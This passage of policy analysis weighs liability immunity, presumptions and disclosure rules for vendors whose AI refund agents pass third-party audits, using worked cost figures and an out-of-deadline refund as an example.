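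Suppose the refund agent's vendor has an 8% chance each year of losing a $1 million lawsuit, an expected cost of $80,000. Full immunity would be worth $80,000 to the vendor, more than the $60,000 cost of an audit. A presumption that halved its chance of losing would be worth only $40,000, so the vendor would need other reasons to buy the audit. Full immunity would therefore attract more vendors than a presumption would, but it would also take more from victims.

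Strong legal protection would also make lenient auditors more attractive, because a vendor would get that protection along with the report. The vendor would then have less reason to fix problems the auditor missed. A law could limit both effects by protecting only the audited version of the agent, and only against the kinds of failure the auditor tested. If the agent refunded a $480 coat two months after the return deadline and the auditor hadn't tested return deadlines, the vendor would get no protection. A vendor would also lose its protection if it had hidden information from the auditor.

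Disclosure is the easiest of these designs to start with, because it needs only a regulator that can check facts. Duties based on an agent's permissions need enough competent auditors to cover the riskiest agents. Legal protection should come last, because a careless audit could take away a victim's right to sue, leaving them worse off than if there had been no audit.
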